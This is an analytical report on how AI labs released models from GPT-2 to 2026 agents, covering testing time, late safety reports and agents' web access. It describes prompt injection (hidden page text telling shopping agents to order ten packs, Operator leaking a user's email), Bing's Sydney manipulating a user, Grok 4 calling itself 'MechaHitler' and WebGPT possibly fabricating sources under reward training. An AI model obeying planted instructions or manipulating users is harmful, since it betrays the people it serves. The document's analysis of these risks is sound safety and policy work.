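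OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as four versions of increasing size, and outside partners studied the larger ones in advance. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plan to publish the largest. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the largest model's texts a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI then published the full weights, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

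The delay in releasing GPT-2 probably achieved less than OpenAI had hoped, because holding back a model only gains the time others need to replicate it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let selected customers use the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, most organisations couldn't afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Before customers could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse. OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially prone to misuse because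 people can easily use them to generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It later dropped the waiting list for the API but kept the reviews and monitoring.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. According to NDTV, Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. Anthropic gave both explanations after ChatGPT's success, so neither is direct evidence of what its managers thought in 2022.

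### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account, and a million people signed up within five days. Developers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI had added a chat window and trained the model to hold a conversation. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes it as one of the rare products that turn a technology from engineering departments into something "your great-aunt Edna knows how to use".

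ChatGPT was also the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI had warned about in 2020. Customers who wanted to build on GPT-3 had needed approval for each application. ChatGPT's users could enter any request, and only the model's trained refusals and an automatic filter could block it.

Little is on record about how OpenAI tested ChatGPT before launch. The company published a blog post but no system card. In the post, it described how human trainers had rated the model's answers, and warned that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and sometimes obeyed harmful requests. It gave no results from tests of whether the model would help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI may have done more testing than it published, but outsiders can't verify that. The company publicly called the product a "research preview", and staff internally called it a "low-key research preview". They evidently didn't expect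 a mass product, which may explain why OpenAI published so little. But OpenAI opened the service to everyone when it could have used a waiting list, as it had with GPT-3.

Even OpenAI's board had no warning of ChatGPT's release, according to Helen Toner, an AI policy expert then on the board. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. As the board of a non-profit, it had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, so it should have had a say in such a launch. PYMNTS reported that she also claimed Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

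Toner is a party to the dispute. She voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned within days. Bret Taylor, who became chairman afterwards, replied that a law firm had reviewed the affair and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. His reply addressed why the board fired Altman but did not dispute her account of the launch. People involved in the review later said that the firm had never put its findings in writing.

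### Bing Chat and the test in India

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, wanted to put the company's newest model into its search engine, Bing. According to Microsoft, the two companies had already set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, well before any law required one. If a model reached certain levels of capability, the board was to review it before its first release and before its use in other products.

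In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, another member of OpenAI's board, learned of it only when an employee took her aside after a board meeting in December 2022. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said of the missing review that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

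Microsoft's account changed over time:

- In February 2023, it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models".
- Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4.
- Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

The first statement may well be true of 2020, but it didn't indicate that an unreleased model was tested two years later. Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. The claim that the board hadn't approved the test is based on the documents and interviews behind the investigation.

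Users in India may have seen Bing Chat's faults early. Fortune (2023) found a complaint about hostile replies dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, but couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic. The Decoder found a complaint from a second early tester. According to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the test after the chatbot's troubles in the West.

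Microsoft introduced the new Bing to a limited set of users on 7 February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of the risks of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Within days of the launch, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him that his marriage was unhappy. Roose wrote that he felt "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", and Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public (Mollman, 2023).

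Microsoft found that long conversations were the main trigger and limited each one to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The limit was crude, but it made a repeat of Roose's conversation much less likely. Microsoft also based the chatbot's answers on sources. In a document on Bing's safeguards, Microsoft (2023) defined an answer as "grounded" if material such as search results supported its statements. Checking answers against sources can catch invented facts, but it isn't designed to catch other problems, such as the chatbot declaring its love for a user.

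Microsoft's initial restriction on access partly worked. The fault emerged while many people were still on the waiting list, and Microsoft added the limit before it opened Bing Chat to everyone.

### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, immediately to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through a waiting list to developers. Between those dates, it spent about six months testing the model and adjusting its behaviour. More than 50 outside experts took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Critics later compared the shorter tests of 2024 and 2025 with this six-month period.

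The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) describes how specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks worked with early versions of GPT-4. Researchers who had tried to extract dangerous information from ChatGPT had mostly used the public version, whose safety training can hide what the model knows.

The same article called the system card "unusually explicit". OpenAI printed dangerous requests alongside answers from both an early version and the released version, so readers could see what the safety training had changed. The system card also reported that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this, but they never tested the final version.

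Outsiders learned much more about GPT-4's possible harms than they had about GPT-2's, but much less about the model itself. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training method and sources of training data, as well as the hardware and computing power behind it, citing both competition and safety. In 2019, it had disclosed that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages.

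The six months also make GPT-4's release look slower than it was. Users in India had the model in a test within five months of the end of training, while OpenAI's testers were still at work. Bing users elsewhere had a version of it five weeks before the system card appeared. A developer's careful testing before its own launch can't protect people who already have the model through a partner.

Internal oversight also had problems. According to the New Yorker investigation, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial ones: letting customers train the model further for their own purposes, and offering it as a personal assistant. OpenAI still had three months before GPT-4's release to obtain the approvals, but the board could not have pressed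 for them if it had relied on Altman's assurance.

### What the releases taught

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for Altman's policy of releasing models often while they are still weak. The rationale is that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and that early mistakes do little harm. The developer can use what it learns from them to improve the next model's safeguards, while the public gets used to the technology. In 2022, after two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that experience had exposed weaknesses in its tests. In The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman said that he had no regrets about ChatGPT and considered its release a public service. He argued that if OpenAI had gone on building in private for years,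 the result would have come as a much greater shock.

The argument makes one claim about developers and another about society, and the evidence for the claim about developers is better. As soon as ChatGPT was released, users and researchers began trying to get dangerous answers from it, on a scale that no team of testers could match. OpenAI said it used lessons from ChatGPT when it prepared GPT-4. Releasing ChatGPT probably made GPT-4 safer, although OpenAI didn't publish enough to show by how much.

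Bing Chat is weaker evidence that developers learn from releasing a product. Microsoft learned from public use that long conversations went wrong, and it reacted within days. But Roose found the fault in two hours without special tools, so a paid tester could have found it before the launch. If the complaints from India were genuine, users had reported it more than two months earlier. A developer learns from a release only if somebody reads the complaints and has the authority to delay the next step.

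Teachers and office workers learned within weeks what a chatbot could do. The Decoder suggested in February 2023 that Bing's launch might speed up the writing of rules for AI, and the pause letter and widespread political attention followed that spring. But institutions had far less time than individuals to respond before the next product arrived. Bing Chat followed ChatGPT after 69 days, and GPT-4 came 35 days after that. Nine days later, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the web and other services. Italy's data protection authority issued its order against ChatGPT only at the end of March. OpenAI had spent about nine months releasing GPT-2, a far weaker model, and had said in advance what might make it stop. It published no such conditions for its releases in 2022 and 2023.

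Competitors also respond to iterative deployment, a drawback that OpenAI tends to leave out of its argument for the practice. Anthropic says it kept Claude back because it feared that response. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, warned board members by email that companies such as Google were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems". Before the launch, OpenAI had asked forecasters how GPT-4 might speed up the race. According to the system card, they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. OpenAI went ahead anyway. If each release shortens the time until the next, developers and the public have less time to learn from it.

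None of these releases caused a known catastrophe. The faults that users found were mostly embarrassing, and the models were weak by later standards. That fits OpenAI's view that early mistakes do little harm, but it is weak evidence about whether the same method would be safe with stronger models.

### The precautions sorted

| Outcome | Precautions |
|---|---|
| Done | GPT-4: red teaming by outside experts, and a system card on the day of release. Bing Chat: restricted access at first. |
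| Done in shortened form | GPT-4: OpenAI kept a waiting list for developers but gave paying ChatGPT users the model at once, and it disclosed less about the model's design and training than it had for GPT-2. |
| Skipped although promised or customary | Bing's test in India: review by the joint safety board. ChatGPT: gradual access and a model card, both of which OpenAI had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. |
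| Not yet in existence | All three products: published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, government institutes that test frontier models, and AI laws requiring tests before release in the countries where the products launched. |

The entry for ChatGPT under "skipped" is open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that two earlier models are too few to establish a practice, and that ChatGPT was a new interface to a kind of model that customers had already used for months. The second argument is weakened by the fact that OpenAI itself identified open-ended access as a risk in 2020.

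The test in India is a much clearer case. The safety board already existed and was supposed to complete its review before the first release, and Microsoft had no deadline but its own to prevent it from waiting.

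## Shorter tests and late safety reports in 2024 and 2025

By the summer of 2025, insiders had accused OpenAI of allowing only days for tests that had taken about six months with GPT-4. OpenAI, Google and xAI had also each launched a model without a safety report. Outsiders can check whether a report was missing at launch by comparing its publication date with the model's launch date, but they need insiders to tell them how long testers had.

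### GPT-4o: one week in the spring of 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

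The tests were the first major use of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy provided for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. In 2023 OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Neither the policy nor the promise set a minimum length for the tests.

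A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. In April he had realised that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in advance and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He considered the week sufficient, but said it was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

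Both sides therefore agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. OpenAI's best argument is its fallback plan, because managers who can launch something else on the planned day are more likely to act on a bad result than managers who would have to cancel. But somebody has to recognise the bad result in time, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. The STREAM standard asks developers to disclose how much time they had for this analysis.

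OpenAI ran a shortened version of its new safety procedure on GPT-4o. The employees who complained were dismayed that the company had treated the procedure as an afterthought, but they expected the model to pass and were not accusing OpenAI of releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

OpenAI also published its GPT-4o test results late. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that OpenAI had announced only that the model posed a medium risk or less, without releasing the test results or even the summary scorecard it had promised. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch.

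### o3: days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. The model was o3, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released it five days after the Financial Times report, nine months after promising its safety team more time.

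The testers compared their few days with the six months allowed for GPT-4. One person familiar with the GPT-4 testing said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

The sources also complained about what the tests covered. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons. In these tests, testers fine-tune a model, or train it further on selected data, to find out what a determined user could get from it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for this purpose. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, OpenAI said that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a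 certain biological task, but it gave no such result for any newer model. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practices and documents them openly, which doesn't address the complaint that it had promised to do these tests.

A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It later told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 had also received final launch candidates. Both accounts could be true if some testers saw only a checkpoint.

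The eight anonymous people chose to speak, and testers are more likely to report having too little time than too much, so their accounts may overstate how rushed the testing was. Their comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4's six months included adjusting the model's behaviour and inventing some of the tests, while the "days" for o3 refer to the time that particular people had with the model. A fair comparison would need the start and end dates of the whole process for both models.

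One outside tester, METR, supported them on the record, though. It had evaluated o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and published its findings on 16 April, the day OpenAI released both. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time". METR had used only simple software to let the model use tools, and expected that more effort would bring out better performance. Its statement is more credible because it depends on OpenAI for early access and so had a reason to keep quiet. METR also thinks that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risk.

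The published record for o3 looks much better than the testimony, because OpenAI put out a system card on the day of release. But a company writes its own card and chooses what to leave out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a zero for explaining how it acquired the data behind o3, because the card named only broad categories such as public information from the internet. A card can also omit how long the tests lasted. The testimony is therefore better evidence about time, and METR's statement supports it, so the claim that testing had become much shorter is credible. None of the eight is reported to have identified a danger in o3 that the tests missed.

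### Whether automation can replace the missing time

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI attributed part of the time saved to automated tests. This is plausible for some of the work, because a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, grade the answers and repeat every attack that worked on the previous model. An automated test can also be better than the slower one it replaces, because more trials estimate the failure rate more precisely.

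The parts that people still do set the limit. Suppose the old process took $T_0$ weeks, and automation reduces a share $a$ of it to almost nothing. The new process then takes

$$T = (1-a)\,T_0.$$

With $T_0 = 26$ weeks, automating half the work still leaves 13 weeks. To finish in one week, OpenAI would have to automate 25/26 of the work, or about 96%. The true requirement is lower because OpenAI could also hire more people to work in parallel and reuse tests it had already designed. But some tasks take a fixed time however many people share them. For example, testing whether a model can coach beginners through six weeks of laboratory work takes six weeks.

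People also have to work out what to test, because an automated test can only check for dangers that someone has already thought of. Once testers had found GPT-4's dangerous capabilities in the second month, OpenAI could check the next model for them on the first day. A short automated test can therefore be as good as a long one for a minor update to a familiar model, but it is a poor substitute for a longer test of a model such as o3, which OpenAI released for its greater ability to reason.

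### Three launches without a report

While the Financial Times was interviewing testers, developers were also falling behind with their reports.

| Model | Public release | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
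| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, but labelled the March version "experimental" and said the safety report would come with the full release. Paying subscribers could use the experimental version from the first day. The label did not limit what they could do with the model, though it may have warned them to expect faults. Critics said the published report lacked detail. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

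OpenAI never planned to write a system card for GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model". That claim had some support, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later. But GPT-4.1 outperformed some current models at programming, and a model can create new risks in one field without leading in all of them. OpenAI also decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models, and so which need a system card.

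xAI had the weakest excuse, because it gave none. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would follow, the company did not respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that xAI had done no safety testing. He said it had evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his questions at the time.

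Users soon found faults that a report might have covered. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on political subjects such as Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views first. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier version of Grok had given itself in a series of antisemitic posts the week before. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. As with Bing Chat, a tester could have found these faults by asking ordinary questions. The faults are little evidence of whether Grok 4 could help with a weapon, which Hendrycks said xAI had tested.

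### What the companies promised in Seoul

The parliamentarians were referring to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul. The UK government listed 16 companies that had agreed to them, from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The commitments are voluntary, and no court or regulator enforces them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, the companies undertook to:

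- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
- be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
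- explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

A company must assess a model before deployment, but its promise to report the results has no deadline. A company that tests a model in March and publishes the results in April can say it has kept both promises. The last promise is weaker still, because a company can keep it by explaining that no outsiders take part. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* observed in May 2024 that no company was giving outside evaluators good access before release. Google had let the British government's institute test an earlier Gemini model, but only with the model's safety training and filters in place.

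OpenAI released GPT-4o eight days before the commitments, so the release could not have broken them. But OpenAI had promised a scorecard in its own framework, and it did not keep that promise until August.

OpenAI assessed o3's risks before release and published its report on release day. The commitments set no minimum length for an assessment, so a hasty one does not clearly break them. But OpenAI departed from its earlier practice and, if the testers are right, from its promises to allow more time and to run fine-tuning tests.

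GPT-4.1 probably falls outside the commitments. They cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and OpenAI could point to o3 as a more capable model. But OpenAI broke with the custom of publishing a system card for every major release when it released GPT-4.1 without one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less clear case. It was plainly a frontier model, and Google had signed in Seoul and joined the White House pledge of 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) commits companies to publishing reports, including the safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases within the pledge's scope. Google eventually published one, so its defence holds on the wording alone. But the parliamentarians have a good argument about the purpose of these promises, since a report can't help people decide whether to use a model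 they have already been using for three weeks.

The release of Grok 4 comes closest to a clear breach of the Seoul commitments. xAI had not joined the White House pledge, so these commitments were its main public promise to other governments and to users. For six weeks after the launch, xAI published neither its test results nor a reason for withholding them. The exception for secrets could justify leaving out details, but hardly the whole report. xAI could still argue that its August report met the commitment to publish, which had no deadline. If Hendrycks is right, xAI had kept its separate promise to assess the model, though the public had no way to check.

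### The wider record of evaluation reports

Five releases are too few to show whether late reporting was typical. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined the reports that developers published with 186 models between 2018 and autumn 2025. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) in seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental impact.

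They count 1,302 first-party evaluation instances at release (87%) and 191 afterwards (13%). The 1,302 is 186 reports multiplied by seven categories, so a report adds seven to the total even if it is empty. The 87% therefore doesn't show that developers nearly always report on time. The score was zero in 873 of the 1,302 instances, about two thirds, which leaves 429 in which the developer reported anything. If all 191 later instances contain real results, they make up about 31% of the 620 instances in which developers reported something.

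Some information about models came out long after their release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 through its API with no accompanying report, and results on its fairness followed a year and a half later. Google and the French developer Mistral took between six and eighteen months to publish environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large. Later reports tended to be more thorough, but many people had already chosen a model by the time they appeared.

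The reports also became less detailed in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The average score for all models fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3, and rose to 0.66 in the third. With only 11 to 22 models in each quarter, a few good or bad reports can change the average a lot. Google had the highest average of any developer in the sample, 1.30, despite its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. All three xAI models scored zero in every category.

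These figures can't settle the dispute over GPT-4o and o3, because Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. A company could test for those dangers extremely well and still score zero. The researchers also measured how much detail a report gives without judging whether the tests were sound. The study isn't designed to detect delays of a few weeks either. Where a developer had updated a document, the researchers used the latest version, so material missing on launch day may count as part of the release.

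They also interviewed ten people, most of whom worked on models or evaluations at companies, universities and non-profits. One employee of a for-profit developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

### Reports on the models of 2026

California's law began to supply some of that force in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a developer can't skip the report on the grounds that a stronger model exists, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Delaying a report, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, could now break the law rather than just a custom.

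The content still differs between companies. OpenAI disclosed the reasoning effort behind its scores for the August update to GPT-5.6, while Anthropic also publishes risk reports in which it uses the evidence to argue how high the overall risk is. Outsiders can dispute such an argument step by step, as METR did with the February report. They have less to examine in a list of scores, even one published on launch day.

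## Internet access in public products

Developers widened AI models' access to the internet over several years, and the risk grew with what a model could do online. In his 2023 complaint, Tegmark treated connecting AI to the internet as a single step.

### Reading, sending and acting

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order one pack of printer paper. A shop has put a line of white text on the white background of its product page, telling AI assistants to change every order to ten packs. The user can't see the line, but the agent reads it along with the prices. A language model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to read. If the agent follows the hidden line, it has fallen for a prompt injection. The damage depends on what the agent can do:

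- **Reading a page.** The agent may wrongly recommend buying ten packs, but the user still decides.
- **Sending data out.** The hidden line could ask for the user's home address, or for anything else the agent has seen. The user may never notice, and can't get the data back.
- **Acting on an account.** If the agent is logged in to the shop, ten packs arrive and the user pays. With an email or bank account it could do more harm, and it could do so by simple mistake, without any attacker.

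An agent that can read live pages can usually send a little data too. To open a page, it sends the page's address to the website, and the address can contain information. If the agent opens an address that ends in the user's postcode, the website's owner can see the postcode.

### WebGPT and the first plugins

OpenAI researchers discussed these risks sixteen months before Tegmark's interview. Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. It could search Bing and follow existing links, but it couldn't fill in forms. The researchers explained that with forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a respectable-looking source for its answer, and that training by reward would probably have reinforced this behavior. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because the model was weak and its browser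 limited. For more capable models, they wanted a higher burden of proof that web access was safe, even during training.

WebGPT's developers worried mainly about what the model might do to the web. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, notes that WebGPT had no defence against a page that tried to hijack it.

The browsing plugin that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in March 2023 could fetch web pages but not submit forms. OpenAI said this limit reduced the risks but did not eliminate them. The plugin ran on a service separate from OpenAI's other systems and showed users which sites it had visited. Another plugin, which had no internet connection, ran code that the model had written. Plugins from companies such as Instacart and OpenTable went further, connecting ChatGPT to services where people shop and book tables.

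OpenAI's red teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections, send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. In response, the company added safeguards, admitted users gradually from a waiting list and kept WebGPT's most important limit on browsing, although the new model was much stronger. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how often injections still worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met a higher burden of proof.

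### Agents that click and type

OpenAI dropped the limit on forms with Operator, an agent that looks at screenshots of a browser and uses a mouse and keyboard. It released Operator to a small group of users on 23 January 2025, with much more evidence than it had given for plugins. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of the agent on 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. The agent made 13 errors, five of them serious or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

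OpenAI then trained Operator to ask the user before steps such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the five serious errors fell by the same proportion, roughly one task in 200 would still end in a serious error. Operator also refused banking transactions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as email when the user stopped watching.

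Despite these precautions, Operator could still leak private data. It kept users logged in between sessions by default. Less than four weeks after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which Operator opened a website where the user was still logged in, copied the user's private email address and leaked it through a text box.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. The result was ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI acknowledged that injections could do more damage there because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted on its own, without monitors or confirmations:

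| Attack through the visual browser | ChatGPT agent | Operator, version based on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% |

The new agent could reach more private data than Operator, and its model was somewhat worse at protecting that data. To compensate, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory and allowed the terminal to download only images and certain datasets. Even so, CAISI's testers later hijacked the agent.

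OpenAI had thus published more evidence as its agents became more capable, which the WebGPT researchers had wanted. But it gave no attack rate at which it would have delayed the launch, so there was no standard for judging whether the evidence met the burden of proof.

### Codex and self-hosted agents

OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, an agent that writes and tests software. When it launched on 16 May 2025, each task ran in a sandbox and the agent had no internet access while it worked, so it couldn't attack a website or send a customer's code to a stranger. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists the lack of internet access among the defences against harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection.

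Eighteen days after launching Codex, OpenAI let users turn on internet access and opened the product to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025). In his announcement, reproduced in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025), Altman mentioned "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks carefully. OpenAI left access off by default, which kept the protection it had assessed in May, but users who turned it on gave up a main defence and had to judge for themselves whether the remaining ones were enough.

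Self-hosted agents, which spread in early 2026, leave even more to the user. The user installs the agent on a personal computer or rented server, connects it to a model and supplies the passwords it needs. The model's developer may still train it to resist injections and watch the account for abuse, but doesn't control the sandbox or decide when the agent must ask permission. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't watch the account either.

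According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer has no network access by default and asks before running a command that needs it. A single option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI labels it dangerous and not recommended. If a user turns it on and harm follows, the user shares the blame with OpenAI, which offered the option.

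### What users gain

A model without web access has no information about events after its training, and it can't show where a fact came from. Nakano and colleagues found that *WebGPT* answered more truthfully than GPT-3, and that references made answers easier for people to check. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 answered about 95% of a set of short factual questions correctly with browsing, a higher share than without it.

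Citations can also mislead. The WebGPT researchers warned that citations made the model's remaining errors look more authoritative, and that their training encouraged it to pick sources human judges would find convincing. A reader who doesn't check them may be worse off than one who knows the model is guessing.

The case for giving agents internet access is that some of their work requires it. Many office tools, such as internal dashboards and suppliers' portals, have no connection for other software, so an agent has to operate them through the browser. A programming agent often needs to download other people's code before it can run a test. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* adds the argument behind iterative deployment, that real use reveals problems a company's own tests miss, though this supports a small trial more than a general launch.

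### The usual controls

**Permitted sites.** A list of approved websites keeps an agent away from most of the internet. GitHub restricts its Copilot coding agent to such a list by default, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made one for Codex. But the Codex list includes GitHub, where anyone can post text, and OpenAI's example of a prompt injection is a bug report on GitHub.

**Cached pages.** By default, Codex running on a user's own computer searches an index of web results maintained by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to instructions recently planted in web pages. It should also prevent the agent from leaking data through the addresses it opens, because the agent never contacts the site. However, results may be out of date, and the index can still include malicious pages.

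**Logged-out browsing.** An agent that isn't logged in to the user's accounts can't spend their money or read their mail. OpenAI recommends this mode in its Atlas browser for any task that doesn't need an account, but many of the most useful tasks require logging in.

**User confirmation.** Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, across 607 test tasks. ChatGPT agent asked in 91% of such cases, and in at least 99.9% of critical steps such as payments. These figures measure only how often the agent asks. A user who has approved many harmless steps may not read the next request closely.

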